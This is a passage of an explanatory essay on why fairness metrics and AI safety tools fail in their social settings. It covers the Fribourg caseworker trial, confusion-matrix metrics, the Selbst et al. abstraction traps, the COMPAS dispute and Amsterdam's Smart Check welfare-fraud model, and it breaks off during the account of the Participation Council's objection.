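# How social context shapes the failure of technical fairness and safety tools for AI

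## Fairness metrics, safety tools and the settings they are used in

People use technical fairness and safety tools to check whether an AI system treats different groups alike and whether it causes harm. These tools include formulas, software packages and routines for probing a chatbot before its release. Most work on a model, its data or its outputs. Critics argue that they often fail because of an abstraction error, in which users treat fairness or safety as a property of a technical component when it belongs to the wider social system the component works in.

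In 2013, for example, the employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg began a trial in its job centres that showed caseworkers a forecast of how long each new job seeker would stay unemployed. Caseworkers tend to be too optimistic about this, and officials hoped the forecasts would help them spot people at risk of long unemployment and support them early. According to the trial's registration, Arni (2026), *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers*, the screen showed the forecast in days, a "job chances barometer" and the caseworker's own estimate for comparison. The forecasts were rough but, on paper, good enough to try. They were off by 58 to 93 days on average, depending on the sub-model, for spells predicted to last about five months. They scored 69 to 90 per cent on a classification test, but the test used the same data the developers had used to build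 the model, which inflates the scores.

The software showed its forecast in a random half of cases, so Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, could compare 1,572 job seekers whose caseworkers saw a forecast with 1,611 whose caseworkers did not. Caseworkers who saw forecasts put extra effort into the people predicted to be unemployed only briefly, who needed it least. They were more likely to call those people back for a second meeting within a month, and those people left unemployment sooner. Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers wanted to avoid blame. Supervisors can compare a client's progress with the forecast, and if a client stays unemployed longer than a favourable forecast predicted, the caseworker can no longer say the case was hard. That explanation is a model built to fit the results, and Arni registered the trial only in 2026, twelve years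 after caseworkers stopped seeing the forecasts. The finding about where the effort went is firmer because it rests on random assignment.

No accuracy test could have detected this problem, which lay in a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, rules, incentives and institutions that make it work. The problem also appeared only in deployment, the use of a system on real people in a particular organisation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise describes AI systems in general as "inherently socio-technical".

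### From a record to a flag

Developers train a predictive model on records of past cases. Each record holds some facts about a person, called features, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. Training searches for the way of combining features that best reproduces the labels. The model then combines a new person's features in the same way and returns a score, often a number between 0 and 1.

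Using a score to make decisions requires somebody to pick a threshold. The textbook chapter *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* gives 0.5 as a common choice. The city of Amsterdam built a welfare model that scored applications on 15 features, and any application above 0.56 went to an investigator, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. If three applicants score 0.41, 0.58 and 0.83, the office flags two of them at a threshold of 0.56 but only one at 0.60, with no change in the applicants or the model. A lower threshold catches more real problems but also flags more people who did nothing wrong. The office has to decide how to trade one against the other, because the right balance cannot be determined from the data.

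A score can still reflect gender or ethnicity when those traits are left out of the features, because other features can act as proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a protected trait or, in other settings, for anything that is hard to measure directly. Amsterdam's designers left such traits out and knew that this risk remained.

### The confusion matrix and five measures

Analysts study a model's errors by sorting its decisions into a four-cell table called a confusion matrix. In a hypothetical example, an office receives 100 applications from each of two groups. The model flags some for investigation, but investigators check all 200, so the correct answer is known for each one.

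| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (flag, real problem) | 15 | 40 |
| False positives (flag, nothing wrong) | 10 | 10 |
| False negatives (no flag, real problem) | 5 | 10 |
| True negatives (no flag, nothing wrong) | 70 | 40 |

The base rate, the share of a group that actually has the outcome, is 20 per cent in group A and 50 per cent in group B. The usual measures are calculated by division, and the first four use the same formulas as Lighthouse Reports.

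| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | all flags ÷ everyone in the group | 25/100 = 25% | 50/100 = 50% |
| False positive share | false positives ÷ everyone in the group | 10/100 = 10% | 10/100 = 10% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ people with nothing wrong | 10/80 = 12.5% | 10/50 = 20% |
| False discovery rate | false positives ÷ all flags | 10/25 = 40% | 10/50 = 20% |
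| Disparate impact ratio | B's selection rate ÷ A's selection rate | reference group | 50/75 = 0.67 |

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups or errs about them, so each row becomes one when the groups are compared. The results depend on the metric. The model is even by false positive share, but it is harder on group B by false positive rate, because applicants in that group with nothing wrong are more likely to face an investigation. By false discovery rate it is harder on group A, where a flag is mistaken twice as often. All of these figures are calculated correctly, and when base rates differ, closing one gap tends to open another, as Amsterdam found. Mitchell, Potash, Barocas and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that there are other definitions of fairness too, since any cell of the matrix can supply one.

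The invented office also has more information than most real ones, which investigate only the people they flag and so never learn how many of the others had a problem. These offices can calculate a false discovery rate and a false positive share, but to calculate a false positive rate they need the number of true negatives, which requires extra checks on people the model did not flag.

The disparate impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of a reference group. "Selection" normally means receiving a benefit, such as a job interview, so the table counts the people whom the office left alone, who made up 50 per cent of group B and 75 per cent of group A. The resulting ratio, 0.67, is below the common warning threshold of 0.80, which comes from US employment law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of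 the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, give the example of a benefit that goes to 67 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.74, and note that many developers now use the rule to gauge whether a tool complies with anti-discrimination law.

The ratio depends heavily on which outcome one counts. If an office flags 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another, 98 and 99 per cent are not flagged. The ratio of those two rates is 0.99, well above the threshold, although people in the first group are twice as likely to be flagged.

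The line's legal status is also uncertain. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, planned to rescind the guidelines that contain the line. The Justice Department has issued an opinion that the commission's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Neither step changes the statute, under which employers can still be liable for unequal results.

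### What each kind of tool examines

In data reweighting, developers make some past cases in the training data count for more and others for less, so that the model no longer picks up a link between a group and the label. Amsterdam's team gave more weight to applicants of Western nationality who were worth investigating and less to those of non-Western nationality, and did the reverse among applicants with nothing to investigate. If the 200 invented cases were training data, a common recipe would count each of group A's 20 problem cases as 1.75 and each of group B's 50 as 0.7, so that both groups contribute 35. It would count each harmless case as about 0.81 in group A and 1.3 in group B, so that both groups contribute 65 and group membership by itself does not help predict the label.

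Developers document where the data came from, what the model is for and how it performed in tests. This documentation helps only if someone with a decision to make reads it.

Fairness metrics examine a system's outputs. So does a bias audit, a structured test of whether outcomes differ between groups, which often consists of running metrics like those above on each group. A fairness toolkit is software or a checklist that helps developers measure or reduce such differences. Aequitas' *The Bias and Fairness Audit Toolkit for Machine Learning* describes an open-source package for audits. Fairlearn, another package, also offers methods for reducing the gaps it finds by changing the model or its decisions. Its documentation, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, states that the package is best suited to lost opportunities and uneven quality of service, "since these are easiest to measure". A checklist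 can also cover how a system is used, with questions about who will act on a score and what happens to a person after the system flags them.

Language models produce open-ended text, and developers test them differently. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In red teaming, testers attack a system to find requests that draw out harmful replies. Both methods examine outputs, while refusal training changes the model itself, using examples or rewards to teach it to decline certain requests. A safety classifier is a separate model that screens requests and replies and blocks those it scores as dangerous. It too has a threshold and produces false positives and false negatives. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a language model from causing harm, including refusals, filters and crisis messages that point users to a helpline.

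The way AI systems are used gets the least attention. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that current assurance work examines model outputs "almost everywhere", and seldom the effects on people over time. Some evidence suggests that this omission matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. In a test reported in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), the same surrounding software raised one model's score to the top of the scale and left another's unchanged, so a score for the model alone would have been a poor guide to how either product performed. Output tests are still worth running, because a filter that misses half the dangerous requests in a laboratory is unlikely to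 do better outside it. But a good score leaves much unknown about how a system will work in use, and proposals such as *CIRCLE* (2026) would add field tests and long-term studies inside organisations.

Organisational review is meant to bring all this together. It is the process by which an organisation decides whether and how to build, buy, launch or keep an AI system. Its scope can be wide. NIST, for example, advises teams to consider whether something other than AI would do the job better, and to trace how a change in a model affects later decisions, such as how many candidates get an interview. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) offers public bodies a way to check their own readiness before a wider rollout, on the view that a model's behaviour is hard to understand apart from the institution around it.

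### Three ways a tool can fail

A tool can measure the wrong thing. Social scientists discuss this as a problem of construct validity, the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. The online chapter *Science and Technology Studies* gives the example of a model meant to predict crime from arrest records. Where policing is racially biased, the gap between arrests and crimes differs by race, and the model learns that difference. Fairness metrics have the same problem, because the label determines which cell a person is counted in. Suppose the investigators in the invented office were too harsh on group B, and 10 of its 40 "true positives" had done nothing wrong. The real false positive rate is then 20 out of 60, or 33 per cent. An audit that relied on the investigators' verdicts would still report 20 per cent, even if it applied the formula correctly.

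A tool can also measure correctly until conditions change. NIST warns that the data behind a system can shift over time, sometimes substantially and unexpectedly. The share of flags that are wrong can then rise sharply, even when the model works exactly as before. In group B, the model catches 80 per cent of real problems and wrongly flags 20 per cent of people with nothing wrong. In an office where only 10 applicants in 100 have a problem, the same model catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the other 90. The false discovery rate rises from 20 per cent to 69 per cent (18 of 26 flags), and investigators now spend most of their time on people who did nothing wrong.

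A tool can change the conditions it is used in, and Fribourg is best read as an example. The forecasts changed what supervisors could see, caseworkers adjusted, and the durations the model was forecasting changed as a result. A later accuracy check might even have shown good results, because caseworkers were trying to keep people with short forecasts from exceeding them.

A tool's result may also be sound and make no difference to what the organisation does. This nearly happened in an earlier Swiss trial, where software predicted which support programme would help each job seeker most and left the choice to the caseworker. According to *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, an account from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, caseworkers never analysed the report for nearly two-thirds of job seekers. The share who entered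 one of the best-rated programmes was 29 per cent in both the treatment and comparison groups. The researchers suspect that caseworkers trusted their own judgement more, or feared that an outside tool would reduce their autonomy. More accurate predictions would have done little for job seekers whose reports were never analysed. A bias audit can also have no effect if it finds a large gap but no one in the company has the authority, or any reason, to delay the launch.

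## The abstraction error and its five forms

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) trace many such failures to abstraction, a habit that computer science students learn early. They treat part of a system as a black box and describe it by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. Someone who writes a sorting program, for example, need not know where the list came from or what anyone will do with it. Abstraction also lets programmers use the same learning method on loan records and arrest records.

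Researchers in fair machine learning treated fairness, like accuracy, as a property of the model itself, and tried to build models that had it. Selbst and colleagues named this the abstraction error. They write that it is a "category error" to call a risk score fair without considering the court that uses it. They are criticizing the field's general method, and think most of the individual papers are excellent on their own terms.

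### From the model to the courtroom

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes three ways to draw the boundary of a system. The algorithmic frame includes only the model, and developers ask how well it reproduces the labels. The paper argues that nobody can even define fairness in this frame, because the data are taken as given. In the data frame, developers also examine the inputs and labels, ask which group each person belongs to, and may reweight the data or constrain the model. Most work on fairness metrics uses this frame. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that turn a score into a decision.

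Selbst and colleagues' main example is the American pretrial hearing, at which a judge releases a defendant, sets bail or orders detention. A risk tool usually predicts only whether the defendant will miss a court date. Its developer may promise that, at certain thresholds, racial disparity will stay below some limit. But the judge's decision determines what happens to defendants, and judges follow the scores inconsistently. Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, a failure to model the whole system in which somebody wants fairness to hold.

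In a hypothetical court, a tool recommends release for 600 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B. The judge follows 90 per cent of those recommendations in group A and 70 per cent in group B, and detains everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio, B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release | 600 | 600 | 1.00 |
| Judge releases | 540 | 420 | 0.78 |

The tool's recommendations were equal across the two groups, but the outcomes are not, and the disparate impact ratio has dropped below the 0.80 warning line although nobody changed the tool. The direction of the overrides matters as much as their number. Suppose the judge also departs from detention recommendations, in 10 per cent of cases in group A and 30 per cent in group B. That frees another 40 people in group A and 120 in group B, which brings the totals to 580 and 540 and raises the ratio to 0.93. An auditor who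 knew only that the judge agrees with the tool more often in group A could not tell these two situations apart. Departures on this scale are realistic, since *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research in which judges followed one pretrial tool 70 per cent of the time.

The remedy for the framing trap is heterogeneous engineering, the sociologist John Law's term for planning the technical parts of a system together with the people around them. To make a call, a mobile phone needs batteries, masts, network companies, regulators and standards bodies, so designing the handset alone is not enough. In the court example, a developer cannot control how judges act, but would study how they read scores and what criticism they face for a bad decision to release someone before promising anything about outcomes.

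### Moving a tool to a new place

The portability trap is carrying a tool from one social setting to another without seeing that its assumptions may not hold there. Programmers admire code that works anywhere, and machine learning encourages this by grouping problems by form. Loan default, reoffending and a bad hire are all yes-or-no predictions, so one method appears to work for all three. Some researchers have designed a "fair wrapper" to put around any classifier.

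Developers often assume either that the recorded data are close to the facts that matter or that the groups are really alike in the relevant respect. If the data show a gap between groups, the gap is real under the first assumption and an error in the records under the second. The right correction depends on which assumption is true locally, and even two courts in the same country can differ enough to matter. According to Selbst and colleagues, statistical methods for adapting a model to new data do not solve this, because they represent a move to a new setting only as a shift in the features and labels and leave out who makes the decision and what it means there.

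The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich found the same pattern in hardware. French engineers designed light bulbs and generators for a development project, but the equipment failed in West Africa. They had assumed certain electrical standards and had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for power. Akrich called such built-in expectations about use "scripts". Selbst and colleagues want developers to write their scripts down, stating what their code is for and where it may not work. They also warn that if a software package is labeled "fair", people may not check whether it suits their setting.

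### Formalism and the COMPAS dispute

The formalism trap is to suppose that a mathematical definition can capture everything people mean by fairness. The best-known case began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in Broward County, Florida, was biased against Black defendants. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) describes the argument that followed. ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labelled "high risk". Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong test, because a high-risk label meant a similar probability of reoffending for both races.

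ProPublica applied a standard called separation, which requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses) to be the same in every group. Northpointe applied sufficiency, which requires a given score to correspond to the same probability of the outcome in every group. Both could be right about the figures. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100, police later rearrest 60 per cent of the people with a high-risk label and 20 per cent of those with a low-risk label.

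| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 25 people, 15 rearrested | 50 people, 30 rearrested |
| Low-risk label | 75 people, 15 rearrested | 50 people, 10 rearrested |
| Base rate | 30% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10/70 = 14% | 20/60 = 33% |
| False negative rate | 15/30 = 50% | 10/40 = 25% |

Each label indicates the same chance of rearrest in both groups, so sufficiency holds. Yet a person in group B who will not be rearrested is more than twice as likely to get the high-risk label as such a person in group A. For that label to mean the same in both groups, more people in the group with the higher base rate must get it. This produces more wrong labels among fewer people who are not rearrested, so their error rate is higher. Computer scientists soon proved that this conflict between sufficiency and equal error rates always arises unless the tool predicts perfectly or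 the base rates are equal.

Mathematics cannot settle which standard to prefer. Selbst and colleagues argue that the choice has to come from the setting. When an employer screens CVs, a false positive wastes an interview, while a false negative denies a good candidate the job. In a pretrial court, a false positive means jailing someone who was wrongly flagged as a risk.

Their deeper objection is that no formula may be adequate. Much of the law concerns procedure, so a firing that is illegal when the reason is race may be legal when the reason is something else. Falling below the four-fifths line only opens a legal inquiry, in which the employer can show that a test is job-related and the worker can answer that an equally effective and less discriminatory test was available. What counts as wrongful discrimination also depends on the culture and the setting and remains disputed, so anyone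 who writes one answer into code is taking a side.

Selbst and colleagues draw on the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker, who studied how technologies settle into a standard form, to explain how a formula can be accepted even if it doesn't solve the problem. At first, different groups want a new device to solve different problems. This period ends in closure, when the relevant groups agree that the problem is solved. Closure can happen without a solution if people redefine the problem to fit the answer they already have. Selbst and colleagues fear this outcome for fairness, since computer scientists and tool companies have far more say than defendants do. They want developers to keep the question open for longer, work with the people a tool will score, and give defence lawyers a formal chance to contest a score.

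### Ripple effects and solutionism

A new tool also changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that receives it, as happened at the job centres in Fribourg. Overlooking this is called the ripple effect trap. A judge might defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as a private company's intrusion. Criminal punishment has at least seven traditional purposes, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution, but a risk score quantifies only one, keeping dangerous people off the streets. Courts may come to give the other purposes less weight because they are not quantified.

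Some of these changes are familiar enough to look for in advance. The computer scientist Rob Kling used the term reinforcement politics for the way existing groups seize on a new technology to defend or extend their power. The sociologist Steve Barley found that when two similar hospitals installed CT scanners, the machines became a resource in an older struggle between radiologists and technicians over who would run them and interpret the images. Another change is reactivity, in which people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. The COMPAS questionnaire asked how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested. Anyone who guesses the question's purpose has a reason to lie, and a model built on honest answers will misjudge those who do. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies and "what if" exercises. In one of their scenarios, a newly elected local government takes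 a tool meant to reduce detention and uses it to keep people in jail.

The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. A developer who starts from a model and keeps adding context never asks whether to build it. Selbst and colleagues think modelling is the wrong approach when people still dispute what fairness means in a setting, or when the setting is too complex to model with the information anyone could collect. For example, a court that wants to detain fewer people before trial could presume release for everyone charged with a non-violent offence, and would not need to score them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (2025) describes a child-welfare study in which parents wanted better hiring, training and decision-making among staff instead of a predictive system.

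For this reason the practical checklist runs through the traps in reverse:

1. Is a technical solution appropriate here at all? (solutionism)
2. Will it affect the setting predictably, so that the problem it solves is still the same problem afterwards? (ripple effect)
3. Can it handle fairness as people understand it, including procedure, context and disagreement? (formalism)
4. Does the model fit the place where people will actually use it? (portability)
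5. Does the frame include the data and the people who matter to fairness in that place? (framing)

A team that finds problems may still build something if it publishes its findings under every heading as limitations. Sometimes the first question, whether to use a tool at all, is already settled, as in Pennsylvania, where a statute requires a risk tool for sentencing.

### A strong claim and a weak one

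The argument contains two claims, one much stronger than the other. The stronger claim is that fairness cannot belong to a component at all, so calling a score fair makes no more sense than calling a number green. The weaker claim is that a guarantee about a component may not hold for the whole system. The invented court example proves the weaker claim with simple arithmetic but does not support the stronger one. In that example, the statement "the tool recommended release equally often in both groups" was meaningful and true, and it showed the judge's part in the gap.

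Some defects also lie in a single component. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) recall Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that several commercial facial analysis systems performed significantly worse on women and on people with darker skin. Those systems had the fault before any customer installed them, and Microsoft and IBM later reported improvements. A defender of the strong claim can answer that unequal accuracy becomes unfair only in use, and that a system that is equally accurate for every group might do more harm in the hands of the police than a faulty one. That may well be true, but it concerns when to call a system "unfair", and the developer has the same work to do either way. The remedies that Selbst and colleagues propose need only the weak claim, since they say that once developers also model the judge, they can again analyse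 fairness as a property of the larger system.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, applies the weak claim beyond fairness to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. He argues that several systems that are each aligned can behave badly as a group, and that a well-behaved group can still cause harm once it operates among institutions and changing incentives.

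However, a wider frame does not answer the formalism objection. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant without regard to the case. Analysts could include the entire court in the frame and find that it treats all groups equally. The defendants would still have a complaint that metrics comparing groups cannot detect, because each was due a proper hearing regardless of what happened to anyone else.

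### Do the traps predict failures?

Großmann's argument about alignment also applies here. If every harmful outcome counts as proof that a system was misaligned, then "misaligned" can explain any harm, and no evidence could refute it. He proposes setting the standard before the outcome is known, as courts do in negligence cases when they ask what a person could have foreseen.

The five traps are broad enough to invite the same misuse, since an analyst explaining a failure afterward will nearly always find one that fits. The ripple effect trap is the worst of the five in this respect because it covers both judges who defer to the score and judges who resist it, so neither result could count against it. In Fribourg, it would have given officials a reason to watch the caseworkers, but little reason to expect extra effort on the easiest cases.

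The framing trap is more useful because a court can test for it before launch. Officials can run a pilot, record how often judges override the tool in each direction for each group, and calculate the expected gap in releases between groups. If judges override the tool evenly, its guarantee may still hold, and the concern was mistaken in that court. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) also looks for problems in advance. It uses known causes of "fairness debt", the liabilities that build up when developers overlook fairness or trade it away, as prompts for identifying hazards, including those among the people who use the software.

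The traps seem more reliable as a list of places to look for problems than as a theory of what will happen. The 2019 paper offers little evidence for the theory, because its court examples are largely hypothetical and many of its real examples concern older technologies. A proper test would also have to count the tools whose guarantees held up in use, which critics have little reason to write about.

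### Where should the frame stop?

If leaving out the judge is an error, then leaving out the prosecutor who requests bail, the officer who made the arrest, or the housing policy that shaped the neighbourhood seems to be an error too. Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can design for all of this, and that including everything would destroy the benefit of abstraction. They advise including at least one technical element and one social one, and stating which parts the fairness guarantee covers. This advice sets a minimum but gives a team no basis for deciding where to stop.

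A better stopping rule is to match the scope of the frame to the scope of the fairness claim. This follows from another remark of theirs, that designers should know exactly which decision a fairness criterion applies to. If a county claims that its detention decisions are fair, the frame has to include everyone who can change the result between the score and the detention order. It can leave out housing policy, as long as the county doesn't claim to have made criminal justice fair.

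Fazelpour and Lipton give responsibility as another reason to stop somewhere. They borrow the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory from political philosophy. Ideal theorists describe a just world and measure how far the actual one falls short. Non-ideal theorists start from an actual injustice and ask what causes it, what would help, and who ought to act. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most fairness research is small-scale ideal theory, in which researchers choose an ideal, write down a metric, and adjust the model until the gap shrinks. But measuring a gap doesn't identify its cause or who should fix it.

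In an experiment with real data from graduate admissions in computer science, researchers used a method that had to admit men and women at equal rates without looking at gender directly. The method used applicants' other characteristics, such as their chosen subfield, as proxies for gender. It favoured applicants in subfields with more women, such as human-computer interaction, and penalised those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. Men and women were admitted at equal rates overall, but women who had applied in the fields with the fewest women were worse off.

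### The case for formal work

Computer scientists still tend to define fairness by its measurable results, though less uniformly than critics sometimes imply. In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from the human sciences. All 45 reviews described fairness as the absence of discrimination in how results are distributed, and 19 treated it as a formal property of the system. But the paper's table lists the same number of reviews that define it by how decisions are made.

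Some researchers think formal fairness measures need more work as well as more social context. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, point out that most measures were written for a single protected trait with two values, so they work poorly for several racial groups, let alone for race and sex together. They also report hearing from colleagues and reviewers that social considerations are not a computer scientist's job, a view they reject.

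Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) make the most forceful defence of algorithms in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They argue that human decisions are opaque, sometimes even to the people who make them. A manager accused of bias may lie, or may not know why one candidate seemed better. With an algorithm, investigators can inspect the training data, see which outcome the developers told it to predict, and rerun the algorithm with one fact about an applicant changed. Records can also show exactly when a human overrode it.

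In the invented court, this means a tool can help an outsider question the judge's decisions. Without a tool, the outsider would see 540 releases in group A and 420 in group B, and the two sides could argue for years about whether the defendants differed. With a tool and a log, the outsider also sees that the judge rejected 60 release recommendations in group A and 180 in group B. The judge may have had good reasons, since a judge may know things the tool does not, but the outsider can now ask about 240 specific decisions. The formal guarantee did not hold for the final outcomes, but it is still useful as a baseline.

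Kleinberg and colleagues warn that discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now unless the law requires organisations to keep the data and the records. Another of their findings is open to the framing objection. They cite a calculation from New York cases that an algorithm could "in principle" allow the city to jail 42 per cent fewer people with no rise in crime. The calculation assumes that the court detains people in the order the algorithm ranks them, so it does not show how judges would use the ranking.

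In response to critics such as Selbst, Abebe and colleagues agree that technology cannot fix injustice by itself, and they list four more modest uses for computing. One is to diagnose a problem, as the facial analysis study did. Another is to make a familiar problem newly visible, as when a book about welfare algorithms reached readers who would not have picked up a book about poverty.

Having to specify a tool's target can also force people to say what they want. Many pretrial tools predict any missed court date, although the legal concerns are flight and violence, and people often miss hearings because they had no transport or confused the time. Once the target is written down, opponents can challenge it. Goals that sound alike can conflict. Suppose a city can give one subsidy, which would cut either one family's risk of financial crisis from 90 to 85 per cent or another's from 40 to 10.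 The city should help the second family if it wants to prevent the most crises, but the first if it wants to protect whoever is worst off.

The remaining use of the formal work is to support rebuttals that critics could not have made without it. The COMPAS theorem covers every way of assigning risk estimates to groups with different base rates, including estimates made by people, so no vendor can truthfully promise a future version that escapes it. Fazelpour and Lipton similarly read the theorem as showing that a decision-maker controls only the decisions, and that no set of decisions can undo all at once the history that made the groups' base rates differ.

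Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that employers have come to treat the four-fifths threshold as a target rather than a warning sign. They also warn that rebuttals can backfire. Campaigners against surveillance cameras used to argue that the cameras did not work, but that argument also supports buying better ones.

Mathematical models can include more of the social setting than they usually have. *Learning Representational Disparities* (2025) models both the algorithm and the human decision-maker, such as a housing agency that awards vouchers. The method compares people's actual decisions with a fairer pattern and suggests, in terms they can interpret, how they might decide differently. This is roughly what Selbst and colleagues asked for in discussing the framing trap, though someone must still decide which pattern is fairer.

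### Changing the decision or repairing the score

Green wants to change the context surrounding the decision. He argues that even a perfectly accurate risk tool would lead courts to detain Black defendants at a higher rate, because past and present discrimination has exposed Black communities to conditions that produce crime. Such a tool would satisfy both separation and sufficiency and still add to the harm.

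Green's alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, has three steps. Reformers first ask whether a gap reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes it worse. If so, they look for ways to narrow the gap upstream, through education or housing for example, or to make an unfavourable decision less damaging. Only then do they ask whether an algorithm could help, perhaps by speeding up the clearing of old criminal records. If the answer to both of the first questions is no, Green considers ordinary fairness metrics appropriate. He notes that several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without a rise in reoffending.

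Green slightly overstates his proposal when he describes it as an escape from the impossibility result. The theorem still holds as long as base rates differ, and reducing that difference could take decades. But his proposal can quickly lower the stakes, because a false positive matters much less if a high-risk label brings a defendant help with housing or treatment instead of jail.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue for repairing the score. They reanalysed the COMPAS data with methods meant to isolate the effect of race, such as matching Black defendants with otherwise similar people. Black defendants' scores were 12 to 19 per cent higher, depending on the method. They also found that common models widen the bias already in the data. The usual objection to correcting this bias is that fairness constraints make predictions less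 accurate and so put the public at risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that accuracy here means accuracy at predicting rearrest. If police arrest Black people more readily, a model that predicts rearrest slightly less well could predict actual crime better.

The argument is good but has two weak points. Matching can account only for recorded differences. There are also, as they acknowledge, no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested, so nobody can directly check whether the repaired model is closer to the truth.

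Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also disagree with Green about whether the racial gap in reoffending is real. Green holds that it is, and that it goes beyond bias in policing and arrests, while they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. If they are right, much of the COMPAS conflict comes from a bad label and technical repair could remove a good part of it, but if Green is right, the conflict would remain even with perfect records.

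## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam also had to distinguish real differences between groups from faults in the records when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city's welfare department began the work in 2019, when such models had already done a lot of harm in the Netherlands. In the childcare benefits scandal, which came to light that year, Dutch officials had used an algorithm to profile parents and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) holds that the tax authority's discriminatory algorithm helped cause the scandal. In Rotterdam, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, another model ranked welfare recipients by their clothing and fluency in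 Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds.

Amsterdam's officials thought they could build a model that outperformed their caseworkers and avoided bias against vulnerable groups. They wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find real problems in a larger share of cases. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The city also had reason to avoid needless investigations because of the harm they can do to applicants. An investigator can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and more than half of the investigations find nothing wrong.

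### How Smart Check scored an application

Under the old procedure, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to the enforcement department. The city planned to have the model do this first screening. The model's 15 features included an applicant's earlier claims, total assets and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity.

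Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each feature and, in its simplest form, adds up the results. In an invented example, an applicant starts from a baseline of −0.4. The model adds 0.3 because she has claimed before and 0.5 because she has had several addresses, then subtracts 0.1 for her assets. The total is 0.3, which a standard formula converts to a score of 0.57, just over Smart Check's threshold of 0.56. Without the points for addresses, she would have scored 0.45 and the model would not have flagged her. Staff can therefore see which feature made the difference, but not whether the past decisions that shaped its curve were right.

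Those decisions came from about 3,400 earlier investigations. The label was "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with.

Training on past investigations also weakens any later fairness test, because officials know the right answer only for the people they chose to check. The remedy is to check a random sample. For *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) interviewed 14 data professionals, mostly from Dutch public bodies. Some said organisations resist random checks because inspectors see little point in visiting people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong, and because the sample has to be very large where real problems are rare.

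The city chose the false positive share as its definition of fairness. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and they wanted every group to bear the same amount of that harm. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

### The Participation Council's objection

In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The members distrusted it, and two more meetings did not persuade them. In response to their criticism, the city reduced the number of variables it was considering for the model and removed some that might introduce bias, including age.

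The council called for an end to the project in a letter of March 2022, before anyone had run a bias test. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the algorithm was "disproportionate", since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

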